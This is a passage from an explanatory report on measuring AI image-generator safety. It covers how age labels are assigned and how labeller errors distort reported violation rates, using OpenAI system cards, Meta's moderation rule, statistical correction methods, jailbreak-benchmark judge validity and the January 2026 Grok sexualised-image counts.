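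The agreement score, a kappa of about 0.98, can be reproduced from the disagreements left after discussion. Two annotators who each call 17% of images "child" would agree by chance on about 72% (0.17² + 0.83² ≈ 0.718). With 63 disagreements in 10,000 images, they agree on 99.37%, and kappa is (0.9937 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718), or 0.98. If they had disagreed about 300 images at first, kappa before discussion would have been 0.89. Kireev and colleagues do not report the number of disagreements before discussion, so readers can't tell from the score how often two people working alone would give the same label.

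Even a high score from separate work would reveal little about boundary cases, because they are probably rare in random web pictures. If only 200 of the 10,000 pictures were boundary cases, the 63 unresolved disagreements would equal almost a third of that number.

Dropping the 63 images hardly affected the detector scores. The best detector found 75.3% of the 1,675 images labelled as showing a child. If all 63 dropped images had been labelled "child", it would have found between 72.6% and 76.2%, depending on how many of them it detected. Excluding doubtful images would matter far more in a set of generated young adults, where such images might make up most of the set, as in the invented example.

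A greater limitation of the 75.3% figure is that many of the detector's misses had nothing to do with judging age. Its image half, Amazon's face-analysis software, found no face in 15.5% of the child images. These images account for more than two fifths of the children it missed when used alone. Some faces were turned away or tiny, and some were drawings. Because the score largely reflects such failures, it doesn't measure how well the detector tells a girl of seventeen from a woman of nineteen.

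Amazon's software gives an age range for each face, such as 16 to 22, so Kireev and colleagues also needed a rule for turning ranges into labels. They tried two. The first counted an image as showing a child if the bottom of any range was below 18, and the second did so if the midpoint of any range was below 18. A face put at 16 to 22 counts as a child only under the first rule, because the midpoint of its range is 19.

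| Rule for the age range | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range below 18 | 64.1% | 5.1% |
| Midpoint below 18 | 61.0% | 2.5% |

Using the same software estimates, the more cautious rule found about 52 more of the child images and wrongly flagged about 215 more of the others, or roughly four false alarms for each extra child image found.

### OpenAI's classifier and doubt as "child"

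When OpenAI added an image generator to GPT-4o in March 2025, it let users upload photographs for editing but did not allow edits to realistic pictures of children. A classifier therefore sorted each upload into "no photorealistic person", "photorealistic adult" or "photorealistic child". According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company chose caution and tuned the classifier to label borderline or ambiguous people as children. OpenAI also designed it to label any picture that showed both an adult and a child as "child".

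OpenAI tested the classifier on close to 4,000 images, about half of them realistic pictures of people. Its recall was 0.97 for the 1,113 images of children and 0.776 for the 919 images of adults, so it missed about 33 images of children and about 206 of adults.

The classifier could have put some of those 206 adults in the category for no realistic person, but only a few. Its recall for any realistic person, adult or child, was 0.99 over 2,033 images according to the card, so it missed about 20 people in all, or at most about 30 allowing for rounding. It must therefore have labelled between 175 and 206 adults as "child", or 19% to 22% of all the adults in the test.

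An earlier OpenAI classifier labelled adults as children much less often. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the version for the company's video generator missed 34 of 1,589 realistic pictures of children and labelled 36 of 1,370 realistic pictures of adults as children, or 2.6%. The decision to treat doubt as "child" probably does not explain the whole rise from 2.6% to about 20%, because that change alone should also have raised recall for children, which stayed at about 97% to 98%. The 2025 test pictures were probably harder, perhaps because they included more young adults. Neither card gives the ages of the people shown or explains who decided which of them were children.

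The 2025 rule is easy to defend as a safeguard because mistaking a child for an adult is the more harmful error. If the classifier takes a woman of twenty-two for a child, she cannot edit her photograph, but if it takes a child for an adult, somebody may be able to alter a picture of that child. The rule would be a poor basis for counting children, since the classifier would label as children about 200 of every 1,000 adults like those in the test.

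### Facebook's moderators and doubt as "adult"

Meta reportedly chose the opposite rule for deciding which sexual images to report as showing a child. The Independent's *Facebook could be letting inappropriate pictures of children through moderation, report alleges* describes a training document, first reported by the New York Times, in which moderators at the consulting firm Accenture were told to "err on the side of an adult" when they could not tell whether someone was a child. Moderators called this "bumping up". Three current and former moderators interviewed for *Internet.gov*, a *California Law Review* article, described the practice, and all three disagreed with it.

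The rule mainly affects what happens outside Facebook. American companies must report apparent child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house that passes reports to the police. If a moderator decides that the person is an adult, Facebook does not report the image to NCMEC, though, as Engadget points out, the company may still remove it for breaking its own rules.

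Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, gave privacy as the reason. An adult who posts a sexual picture of herself could have it sent to investigators because a moderator thought she looked young. Davis also said it was unclear whether the law would protect Meta if it reported an image by mistake. The statute requires companies to report "apparent" material but does not define "apparent".

The critics think the rule leaves images of real children unreported. *Internet.gov* concludes that it almost certainly leads to under-reporting, and suggests that Facebook may want to keep mistakes out of a shared database of known images or to look better by reporting less. It offers no direct evidence for either motive. According to The Independent, moderators also said that too many mistaken reports would earn them a bad performance review. This can strengthen the rule's effect, since a moderator who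 is fairly sure that a girl is sixteen risks a penalty for reporting the picture and may risk none for letting it pass.

Suppose moderators' age guesses follow the normal curve used earlier, with a standard deviation of two years, and moderators are in doubt whenever a guess falls between 16 and 20. If they treat doubtful cases as adults, they miss about 69% of people who have just turned seventeen and report about 7% of nineteen-year-olds. If they treat doubtful cases as children, they miss about 7% of people who have just turned seventeen and report about 69% of nineteen-year-olds. Apple, Snap and TikTok told the New York Times that they report any sexual image when they are in doubt.

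A rule that favours "adult" also burdens some children more than others. The moderators compared each person with a chart of the Tanner stages of puberty, though Davis said this was only one factor among several, such as the face. *Internet.gov* points out that a child who matures early is less likely to be identified as a child this way, and that Black and Hispanic children tend to pass through the stages sooner. Moderators would more often be unsure about such children and, under the tie-break rule, would label them as adults.

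The critics' best argument is that NCMEC's analysts can catch an adult reported by mistake, because they review the images companies report, but they don't review images of children whom moderators labelled as adults. However, *Internet.gov* itself describes NCMEC as underfunded and slow to process the reports it already receives, and many more doubtful reports could delay the urgent ones. Weighing these harms requires figures on how many doubtful images show children, which neither Meta nor its critics have supplied.

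Meta answered the criticism by saying that it sends NCMEC more material than all other technology platforms combined. It made 27 million reports in 2021. That total depends partly on how moderators handle doubtful cases, but also on how many images people upload and how many are copies of known material that software recognises, so it can't show whether moderators miss many children.

### Combining several votes

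Asking more raters is the usual alternative to letting one rater's doubt decide the label. The simplest method is majority voting, in which an odd number of raters each choose "minor" or "adult" and the more common answer becomes the label.

Majority voting works well when raters make independent mistakes and each rater is right more often than wrong. In the earlier calculations, a single rater mistook about 31% of people who had just turned seventeen for adults. A majority of three such raters would do so 23% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 2%.

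The number of votes needed is also a tie-break rule. NCMEC adds an image to its database of known abuse material only if three analysts independently agree that it belongs there. If age were the only question and each analyst had a 69% chance of recognising a seventeen-year-old as a minor, all three would do so only 33% of the time. All three would wrongly call a nineteen-year-old a minor only 3% of the time. A unanimous vote makes sense for that database because matching software will flag every copy of an image in it, but requiring unanimity would give a poor estimate of how many images show minors.

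Repeated judgements from an automated grader can also be combined into one label. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), an AI grader judged each test image ten times, and a "consensus" of the ten judgements determined whether the image broke any of the company's policies. OpenAI does not define "consensus". If the grader flags a borderline image on 60% of its attempts, a rule requiring at least six flags out of ten would label it a violation 63% of the time, while a rule requiring all ten would do so less than 1% of the time.

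### Weighting raters by their errors

Majority voting gives a careless rater the same weight as a careful one. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each rater is, even when nobody knows the right answers. They developed it for clinicians who had given conflicting assessments of the same patients. In the Dawid–Skene model, each image has a hidden true label, and each rater has a sensitivity and a false positive rate of their own. For labels of "minor" and "adult", the calculation runs as follows:

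1. Give each image a provisional probability of showing a minor, usually the share of raters who said so.
2. Treat those probabilities as if they were correct, and work out from them the base rate and each rater's sensitivity and false positive rate.
3. Use these rates to calculate a new probability for each image, so that reliable raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

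The third step can overturn a majority vote. Suppose the model estimates a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% for Anna, and 60% and 40% for both Ben and Carla. Half of the images show minors. Anna calls the woman at the party a minor, and the other two call her an adult.

Anna's answer is nine times as likely if the figure is a minor (0.9 / 0.1). Ben's and Carla's answers are each two thirds as likely in that case (0.4 / 0.6). Multiplying the even starting odds by these ratios gives 1 × 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4, so the probability of "minor" is 80%, although two of the three raters said "adult". If only 20% of the images showed minors, the starting odds would be one to four and the probability would be exactly 50%, so the same three votes would again need a tie-break rule.

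The model is useful when some raters are careless or read the instructions differently, as with the police analyst whose estimates were years higher than a colleague's. In its basic form, though, it assumes that raters err independently once the true label is fixed. It also has no term for how hard a picture is to judge, and raters tend to make the same mistakes on hard pictures.

### What more votes cannot remove

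Suppose evaluators collect labels for 100 people who have just turned seventeen. Seventy of them look their age, and each rater has a 31% chance of calling any one of them an adult. The other 30 look nineteen to everyone, so that chance is 69% for them.

| Raters per image | Wrong among the 70 who look seventeen | Wrong among the 30 who look nineteen | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 69% | 42% |
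| 3 | 23% | 77% | 39% |
| 25 | 2% | 98% | 31% |

Adding raters nearly eliminates errors in the first group but makes them nearly certain in the second, so the overall error will not fall below 30% no matter how many are added.

The Dawid–Skene model does not solve this problem. If nine raters label the 30 older-looking teenagers as adults and a tenth correctly labels them as minors, the model will estimate that the teenagers are adults and that the tenth rater has a high false positive rate. It will then give the tenth rater's labels less weight on every other image. As with the Dartmouth ratings, only dates of birth would reveal the mistake.

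Ten judgements from one AI grader are especially likely to share an error because they come from the same trained model. Repeating the question removes only the variation between attempts. OpenAI warns in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) that its automated policy labels may contain errors, but it gives no separate error rates for pictures of children and adults.

If the label is meant to record apparent age instead, "adult" is correct for all 30, and a larger panel comes closer to the truth.

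### Keeping the doubt

A soft label avoids the tie-break. The evaluator asks many raters whether the person looks like a minor and stores the share who say yes. If 11 of 20 raters say yes for the woman at the party, her label is 0.55.

Soft labels also give better totals than forced ones. The ten percentages in the invented set sum to 5.5, which is the best estimate of how many figures pass for minors if the rater's percentages are right. The four rules gave six, nine, and two out of ten, and two out of three. An evaluator can also apply any of the four rules to the percentages later, but can't recover the percentages from the labels alone.

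Estimating the share of viewers who would choose a label takes a fair number of raters. Suppose 60% of all viewers would judge a figure to be a minor. A panel of five will produce a majority for "adult" about 32% of the time, and the share answering "minor" can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. With 100 raters, that share will usually fall within ten points of the true 60%.

A percentage attached to a label can also mean different things. In the example with Anna, 33% of raters said "minor", while the Dawid–Skene model gave 80%. The 33% describes how the figure looked to three people, and the 80% is the probability that the figure is in fact a minor, given how reliable those people are. For a real person whose birth date is missing, the probability is more useful. A wholly synthetic boundary case may have no true age, so the share of raters comes closer to what the label is meant to record,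 provided that the raters resemble the viewers whose impression counts.

### Who the raters are

A panel's answer depends on who is in it. Suppose 60% of people in one group would call a picture harmful, and 40% of people in another. If 70% of a panel comes from the first group and the rest from the second, about 54% of the votes will be for "harmful". If the proportions are reversed, the share falls to about 46% and the majority label becomes "not harmful", even though nobody has changed their opinion.

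Two public datasets let researchers see such shifts in safety ratings. Lora Aroyo and colleagues released DICES, a set of chatbot conversations, in 2023. Dozens of people rated each conversation, and in one part of the dataset more than a hundred did. DICES includes every rating with the rater's background, so researchers can compare how different groups rated the same conversation. DIVE, from Charvi Rastogi and colleagues in 2025, does the same for images generated from 1,000 requests. The demographic groups differed significantly in how harmful they found the images, and the differences depended on what an image showed.

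Neither dataset measures whether a rater's background affects their judgement of age. That evidence comes from the face studies, where raters were less accurate with adults of another ethnic group. But a safety label often depends on both whether the figure is a minor and whether the content is harmful, so two panels could agree on how old the woman with the wine glass looks and still give her different labels.

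The wording of the question can have a similar effect. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people of different ages, genders and ethnic groups to rate 1,000 generated images, about 50 each. Each person scored how harmful they found an image themselves and how harmful they thought other people would find it. The scores for other people were consistently higher, by an amount that varied between demographic groups. The labels therefore depend on which question an evaluator asks. Answers to "Does she look under 18 to you?" and "Would most people think she is under 18?" may differ in the same way, though the study did not test questions about age.

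The raters could also leave comments, and Wang and colleagues analysed all 5,372 of them to find out what the task's categories of bias, sexual content and violence had left out. Many comments described an emotional reaction, most often fear, which had 233 mentions. Nearly half of the mentions of fear were about violent images, but the next largest group was about images that raters had labelled "not harmful". A picture of a child who seemed about to fall distressed some raters, although that danger fits none of the three categories well.

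Other comments were about how well the generator worked. Distorted faces disturbed people even when the subject was harmless, as did images that didn't match the request. In one image, red paint looked like blood. Twenty-eight raters gave violence as a reason for finding it harmful, four called it not harmful, and one pointed out that the written description said it was paint. Age labels raise the same difficulty when the requested age differs from the apparent age. If it's unclear from the instructions which age counts, each rater has to decide alone.

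The comments are better evidence of what the task lacks than of how many raters want it, because a third of the raters left none, while 90 of them left more than 20 each and wrote over a third of the total. Wang and colleagues recommend more flexible guidelines and more room for raters to explain themselves. For age, however, raters who apply their own idea of "ambiguous" produce labels that can't be compared. A fixed question with a space for comments would avoid most of this problem. A rater could answer "minor" for the woman at the party and add that her face looks twenty but her clothes look like a schoolgirl's.

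## How label errors change measured vulnerability rates

The vulnerability rate an evaluator reports is the share of pictures labelled as prohibited. If prohibited outputs are rare, most of those labels can be wrong, even when the labeller gets 98% of all pictures right.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

Suppose a company bars its image generator from showing minors drinking alcohol. An evaluator collects 10,000 generated pictures like the one of the woman at the party. Each shows one person with a glass of wine, so a picture breaks the rule only if that person is a minor. By the evaluator's chosen standard, 50 of the people are minors, so the true violation rate is 0.5%.

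An automated labeller correctly flags 45 of the 50 minors (90%) and wrongly flags 199 of the 9,950 adults (2%). The evaluator counts all 244 flags as violations and reports a rate of 2.44%, nearly five times the true rate. Precision is about 18%, because only 45 of the 244 flagged pictures show minors.

The same sum works for any test. With *p* for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false positive rate, the measured rate *q* is

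*q* = *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

The term *p*·*s* comes from minors the labeller correctly identifies, and (1 − *p*)·*f* comes from adults it mistakes for minors. If the generator never drew a minor, *p* would be zero and the measured rate would still be 2%.

Now suppose the company retrains the generator and halves the true rate to 0.25%. The measured rate falls only to about 2.22%, so a 50% improvement looks like a 9% improvement. The drop would also be hard to distinguish from chance. With 10,000 pictures from each version, chance alone often moves the difference between two such rates by 0.2 percentage points, about the size of the drop. With perfect labels, a fall from 50 violations to 25 would be too large to attribute to chance.

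The labeller overstates the violation rate only when violations are rare. If 60% of the figures were minors, the measured rate would be about 55%, because missed minors would outnumber false alarms. The two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of about 17%. The true rate may be higher than that in a test built from requests meant to cause violations, and it is probably far lower in ordinary use. The same labeller can therefore understate the problem in the test and overstate it in ordinary use.

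### Working back to the true rate

An evaluator who knows *s* and *f* can solve the equation for *p*:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, this gives (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.005, the true rate of 0.5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen correction, in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Researchers have recently applied this correction to AI judges, which are models that grade the outputs of other models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the same equation, written with specificity (1 − *f*) in place of the false positive rate. Evaluators have to estimate *s* and *f* by comparing the judge's labels with human labels on a smaller set of examples, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing a confidence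 interval with the corrected rate. It also proposes a way of choosing the human-labelled examples that makes the interval narrower.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example from another field. Its researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to classify whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs that people had also labelled, the model correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of the other 94 as similar, so *s* was 87.1% and *f* was 3.2%. The researchers used these rates to correct the model's results on a much larger set. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time with a new sample of papers and new values of *s* and *f*, to see how much the result varied.

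Three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false positive rate from about 0.7% to 9%. That uncertainty has a limited effect on the measured rate if similar pairs are common, but it would be much larger than the rate itself in a search for violations that make up 0.5% of outputs.

### When the correction fails

The formula divides by *s* − *f*, so it is undefined when a labeller flags cases and non-cases equally often, which also means the flags carry no information. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore requires *s* to exceed *f*, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is still unstable when the gap is small. If *s* is 30% and *f* is 20%, an error of one percentage point in the measured rate moves the corrected rate by ten points.

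A labeller can be far better than that and still defeat the correction when violations are rare. In the wine example, the measured rate is 2.44% and almost all of it is false alarms, so the answer depends on knowing *f* very precisely:

| Evaluator's estimate of *f* | Evaluator's estimate of *s* | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 90% | 0.73% |
| 2.0% | 90% | 0.50% |
| 2.2% | 90% | 0.27% |
| 2.5% | 90% | Below zero |
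| 2.0% | 80% | 0.56% |
| 2.0% | 100% | 0.45% |

An error of 0.2 percentage points in the false positive rate changes the corrected rate by almost half, whereas a ten-point error in sensitivity changes it by about a tenth. To know the false positive rate to within 0.2 points, the evaluator would have to check the labeller on roughly 20,000 pictures of adults. That is twice as many as the test contains, so having people label the test itself would be less work.

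A corrected rate below zero cannot be the generator's true rate. It means that the labeller flagged fewer pictures than the estimated false positive rate *f* alone would produce, either by chance or because the estimate is too high for these pictures. Reporting zero instead hides this problem. The better conclusion is that the true rate is too low for this labeller to measure.

A measured rate of zero has a different problem, because *p*·*s* is zero both when there are no violations and when the labeller cannot recognise them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that monitored software agents handling transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and on one batch it reported no failures. The paper concludes that a 0% rate from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently labelled some of the data.

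The correction also assumes that *s* and *f* are the same in the test as in the examples used to estimate them. This is a strong assumption for age, because both rates depend on how many of the people are close to 18.

### How one labeller can rank two models wrongly

Evaluators often publish rates to compare systems. A shared labeller's errors cancel in the comparison only if the labeller makes the same errors on both systems.

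Suppose the evaluator tests two generators, A and B, with the same requests and the same labeller. B draws minors half as often as A, but the adults it draws look slightly younger, so the labeller mistakes 4% of them for minors, compared with 2% of A's adults.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 4% |
| Measured rate | 2.4% | 4.2% |
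| Corrected, using A's error rates for both | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Corrected, using each model's own error rates | 0.5% | 0.25% |

B is safer than A by this rule but appears less safe. Correcting both rates with the error rates from A makes the comparison even less accurate, because B then seems to break the rule five times as often as A. One set of error rates can correct the results for several models only if the judge errs equally on all of them, an assumption that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls "judge invariance."

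Even a small difference in apparent age can reverse the ranking. If the labeller's age estimates scatter around apparent age with a standard deviation of two years, it will label as minors 2% of figures who look 22.1 and 4% of figures who look 21.5. That seven-month difference, which few viewers would notice, is enough to reverse the ranking. Castleman and Korolova's annotators saw much larger gaps in apparent age between groups of figures produced by a single generator.

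In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use the same equation to make the general argument about attack success rates, the usual name for vulnerability rates in research on jailbreaks (attempts to make a model comply with requests it should refuse). In their example, two systems each produce a prohibited response to half of the attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, as they would be if the judge had a sensitivity of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on one system, and 90% and 30% on the other. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge's errors can be mostly false negatives on one system and mostly false positives on the other.

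They also cite a real case in which researchers testing Anthropic's Claude 2.1, a 2023 model, noticed that their judges often mistook its particular way of responding safely for a harmful response. This seldom happened with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each system. Few studies do so, and for age labels it would require checking a sample from every generator compared.

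### Rates that count different things

Two rates can also differ because the evaluators counted different events. In one comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. They scored their own method on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, but scored the rival on a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so much of the gap could come from the counting rule.

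Label errors accumulate when an evaluator requests several pictures and counts the request as a failure if the labeller flags any of them. If a generator never draws a minor but the labeller wrongly flags 2% of its pictures, the measured rate is 2% with one picture per request. With 50 pictures per request, the measured rate for the same generator is about 64%, provided the errors are independent.

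The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate even more than the number of attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored eight kinds of attack on three language models. For one kind, the average success rate was 96.0% when a program searched the responses for keywords and 2.7% when a language model judged them against written instructions. A gap this wide is hard to explain as random error in measuring the same thing. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the order of two other methods. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) says that different evaluators "encode different definitions of jailbreak success". In a test about minors, "looks under 18 to most viewers" and "looks clearly under 18" are also different definitions, and two careful labellers who each follow a different one will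 report different rates.

Some errors come from requests that are labeled harmful when they are borderline or harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests about political activity that an earlier study had treated as harmful. They judged that answering would clearly break the developer's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A judge that records whether the model complied will count an answer to any of the ten as a violation, even if it always identifies compliance correctly.

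### One and four pictures in the ChatGPT Images 2.5 card

OpenAI published rates of this kind in September 2026 with ChatGPT Images 2.5. It ran requests designed to produce prohibited images through the whole system, including the filters that block images before users see them. An automated evaluation then sorted the outcomes. The table gives the results for sexual content, with the most important rate in the first row. Sunburst and Flare are the two new models.

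| Outcome | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 (older system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe image shown | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Unsafe image blocked | 89.1% | 84.5% | 87.6% |
| Safe image | 10.4% | 14.5% | 10.4% |

By these figures, Sunburst shows a quarter as many unsafe images as the older system. OpenAI does not give the number of requests in the category, but all nine percentages fit a set of 193 requests. With 193 requests, the first row would represent one, two and four images. This is an inference, and a multiple of 193 would also fit.

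With counts that small, chance could easily explain the difference. One image in 193 is compatible with a long-run rate of up to about 2.9%, and four in 193 are compatible with a rate of 0.6% to 5.2%. OpenAI compared the systems using an exact McNemar test, which uses only the requests on which two systems had different outcomes. It reported no statistically significant difference in the share of unsafe images shown, in this category or overall.

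If the counts are right, the test could not have found a significant improvement in sexual content. Even if Sunburst had shown no unsafe images, only four requests would have had different outcomes on the two systems, all in Sunburst's favour. If the systems were equally safe, four differences would all favour the same system one time in eight by chance, which is above the usual threshold of one in twenty. A significant result would have required at least six failures by the older system, with Sunburst avoiding all of them. OpenAI writes that the new models perform "on par with or better than" the old one and that minor regressions are not significant. By the same test, the apparent improvements in unsafe images shown are not significant either.

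Label errors could also change the measured rate. If the set had 193 requests, the filters stopped 172 of Sunburst's and only 21 images remained. The automated evaluation labelled 20 of these safe and one unsafe. If one of the 20 was a violation, Sunburst's rate doubles from 0.52% to 1.04%. If the single unsafe label was a mistake, the rate is zero. A 5% false positive rate on safe images would produce about one mistaken unsafe label on average. OpenAI acknowledges that the labels may contain errors, but nobody can correct the measured rates without error rates for each model.

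The 0.52% is for a category that covers sexual content in general, so it can't be used as a rate for images of minors. OpenAI mentions additional evaluations concerning minors but gives no results from them in the card.

### Software first, then a person

When software produces too many false alarms, evaluators often have a person check everything it flags. If the software and the reviewer make independent mistakes, their sensitivities multiply, and so do their false positive rates. Suppose a reviewer in the wine example confirms 80% of the flagged minors and wrongly confirms 5% of the flagged adults. Their combined sensitivity is 72%, and their combined false positive rate is 0.1%. Precision rises from 18% to 78%, but the share of minors missed rises from 10% to 28%.

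But the adults who reach her are mostly people the software flagged as young-looking, and they will often look young to her too. If she wrongly confirms 30% of them, the combined false positive rate is 0.6% and precision is only about 38%.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) illustrates what a human check can and cannot correct. Users of the social network X can publicly ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter a picture, and it posts the result as a reply. The study measured how often these requests produced sexualised images of real people, apparently without their consent. It did not count minors. From conversations collected between 19 February and 27 March 2026, the researchers analysed 50,041 in which Grok had made an image.

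An open-source model, Qwen3.5, flagged 2,643 of these conversations, or 5.3%. One annotator reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all the conversations. The other 42% of the flags were wrong, even though the model wrongly flagged only about 2.3% of the conversations that were not cases, assuming it missed none. Without the review, the published rate would have been 1.7 times as high.

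The review could not find cases the model had missed. Fontana and colleagues think there were few, because the model's sensitivity was 98.5% for recognising a request and 98.3% for recognising that Grok had complied. They measured sensitivity on 200 conversations that three people had labelled. The model had flagged 100 of these, but only one in nineteen conversations in the full collection, so the check over-represented flagged cases and overestimated sensitivity.

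The two percentages are consistent with one missed case for each label (1 of 67 and 1 of 59). If both misses were the same unflagged conversation, then one of 100 unflagged conversations was a real case. At that rate, there would be about 470 missed cases among the 47,398 conversations the model left unflagged. The true rate would then be about 4%, and the model's sensitivity about 76%. A single miss is very weak evidence, so the number of missed cases could be anywhere from a dozen to 2,600.

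Fontana and colleagues give the rate as 2.94% to 3.05%, depending only on whether they include 57 conversations in which the user seemed to be requesting a picture of themselves. They acknowledge that they did not calculate how annotation errors affect the results, partly because doing so would have exposed more people to disturbing images.

### The Grok counts of January 2026

Researchers had published several counts of Grok's images two months earlier, after X introduced an image-editing feature in late December 2025 and users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The counts for minors range from zero to more than 23,000.

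In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) of the non-profit AI Forensics collected 20,000 images and used a small Google Gemini model to estimate the apparent age of the people in them. The model classified about 400 images (2%) as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud examined those images by hand and identified 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire, such as swimwear.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a total of about 4.6 million. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) gives the fullest account of its method. An OpenAI model scored how likely each image was to be sexualised, to be photorealistic and to show a minor. Staff then reviewed the images the model flagged as likely to show a child and kept those in which the person clearly appeared to be under 18.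 They found 101 sexualised images of children. The Center's table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* scales this up to an estimate of 23,338 in the total.

Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and put the number at "literally zero", according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

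| | AI Forensics | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of images | 25 December to 1 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | 20,000, not exhaustive | 20,000, random sample |
| Software | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | An OpenAI model |
| Age standard | Looks 18 or younger | Clearly under 18 |
| Human review | Images flagged for age | Images flagged as likely to show a child |
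| Result | About 400 of any kind; 30 in minimal attire | 101 sexualised |

The 400 and the 101 measure different things. AI Forensics' later policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), notes in a footnote that the people in the 2% were "not necessarily in minimal attire", so the figure includes ordinary pictures of children. The brief also describes them as appearing "under 18", whereas the original report had "18 years old or younger". The new wording excludes people who look exactly 18. Many people in the sample probably looked close to that age, since the median apparent age of the women was 22.5.

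A fairer comparison is between the 30 and the 101, but Bouchaud and the Center also used different definitions. Bouchaud's 30 images show "young, sometimes very young, women/girls", which may include some adults. The Center counted only images showing someone clearly under 18, but its definition of a sexualised image was broader. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, that definition covered sexual positions and situations as well as underwear, swimwear and similar clothing. Chance does not explain the gap, because repeated samples would typically give 20 to 43 images where Bouchaud found 30, and 82 to 123 where the Center found 101.

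The dates may explain part of the difference. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok image of himself. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. Six of the eight days that AI Forensics covered came before the surge, while nearly all the images in the Center's total came after it began. People who joined in January may have asked for different pictures. But the content as a whole had not changed threefold, since AI Forensics found minimal attire in 53% of its images and the Center classed 65% of its images as sexualised.

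The Center used a random sample, so it could scale its result up to an estimate for the whole collection. Bouchaud explicitly claims no validity beyond the images collected, so it would be a mistake to scale up the figure of 30 in the same way.

The labelling models may also explain some of the difference, since the two groups used different ones and such models' accuracy on age depends on the images and the question asked. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and confirmed the shares for clothing and gender. But at an age rate of 2%, only about two of those images would have shown someone who looked 18 or younger, so the check provides almost no information about errors in age. If both groups had labelled the same set of images, they could have measured how much of the gap came from the models. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from each of the differences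 in definition, dates, sampling and labelling models.

The counts agree better where the definitions are closer. The Times estimated that 1.8 million images, or at least 41%, most likely contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center counted about three million sexualised images, or 65%, but included men and children. Almost two million of those showed women, which is close to the Times's estimate even though the two groups used different software and slightly different dates.

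Musk's zero can't be compared with the two groups' figures because he referred to naked minors, whereas both groups counted pictures of children in bikinis. He also described what he knew rather than the result of a search, so his zero could reflect missed cases, as could any measured rate of zero from a labeller whose sensitivity is unknown.

The Internet Watch Foundation, which classifies child abuse material for British law enforcement, applied a legal standard instead. Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the Foundation had found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 on the dark web, which users had allegedly made with Grok. The Foundation had found nothing as clearly illegal from the chatbot on X. The Center's count of 101 images and the Foundation's finding about X can both be correct, because an image can be sexualised by the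 Center's definition without being clearly criminal.

The January figure of 65% and the spring figure of 3% are based on different definitions, so they don't show a twentyfold fall. The Center counted any photorealistic picture of someone in revealing clothing, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request for intimate imagery of a real person. Some of the decline was real. AI Forensics found that the share of images with minimal attire had dropped below 10% by 13 and 14 January, after X restricted the feature.

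### How uncertain is 23,338?

Each image in the Center's sample stands for about 231 images in the total. The sample's count of 101 sexualised images of children would vary by chance between random samples of 20,000, with a standard deviation of about ten (the square root of 101). A 95% range runs from about 81 to 121 images, which scales up to between 19,000 and 28,000, so the last three digits of the 23,338 estimate are not meaningful.

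This range assumes that every label is right. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) identifies the software as GPT-4.1-mini and reports an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and it depends on how common cases were in the test set. If precision and sensitivity were both 95% and half of the test images were cases, the false positive rate was 5%.
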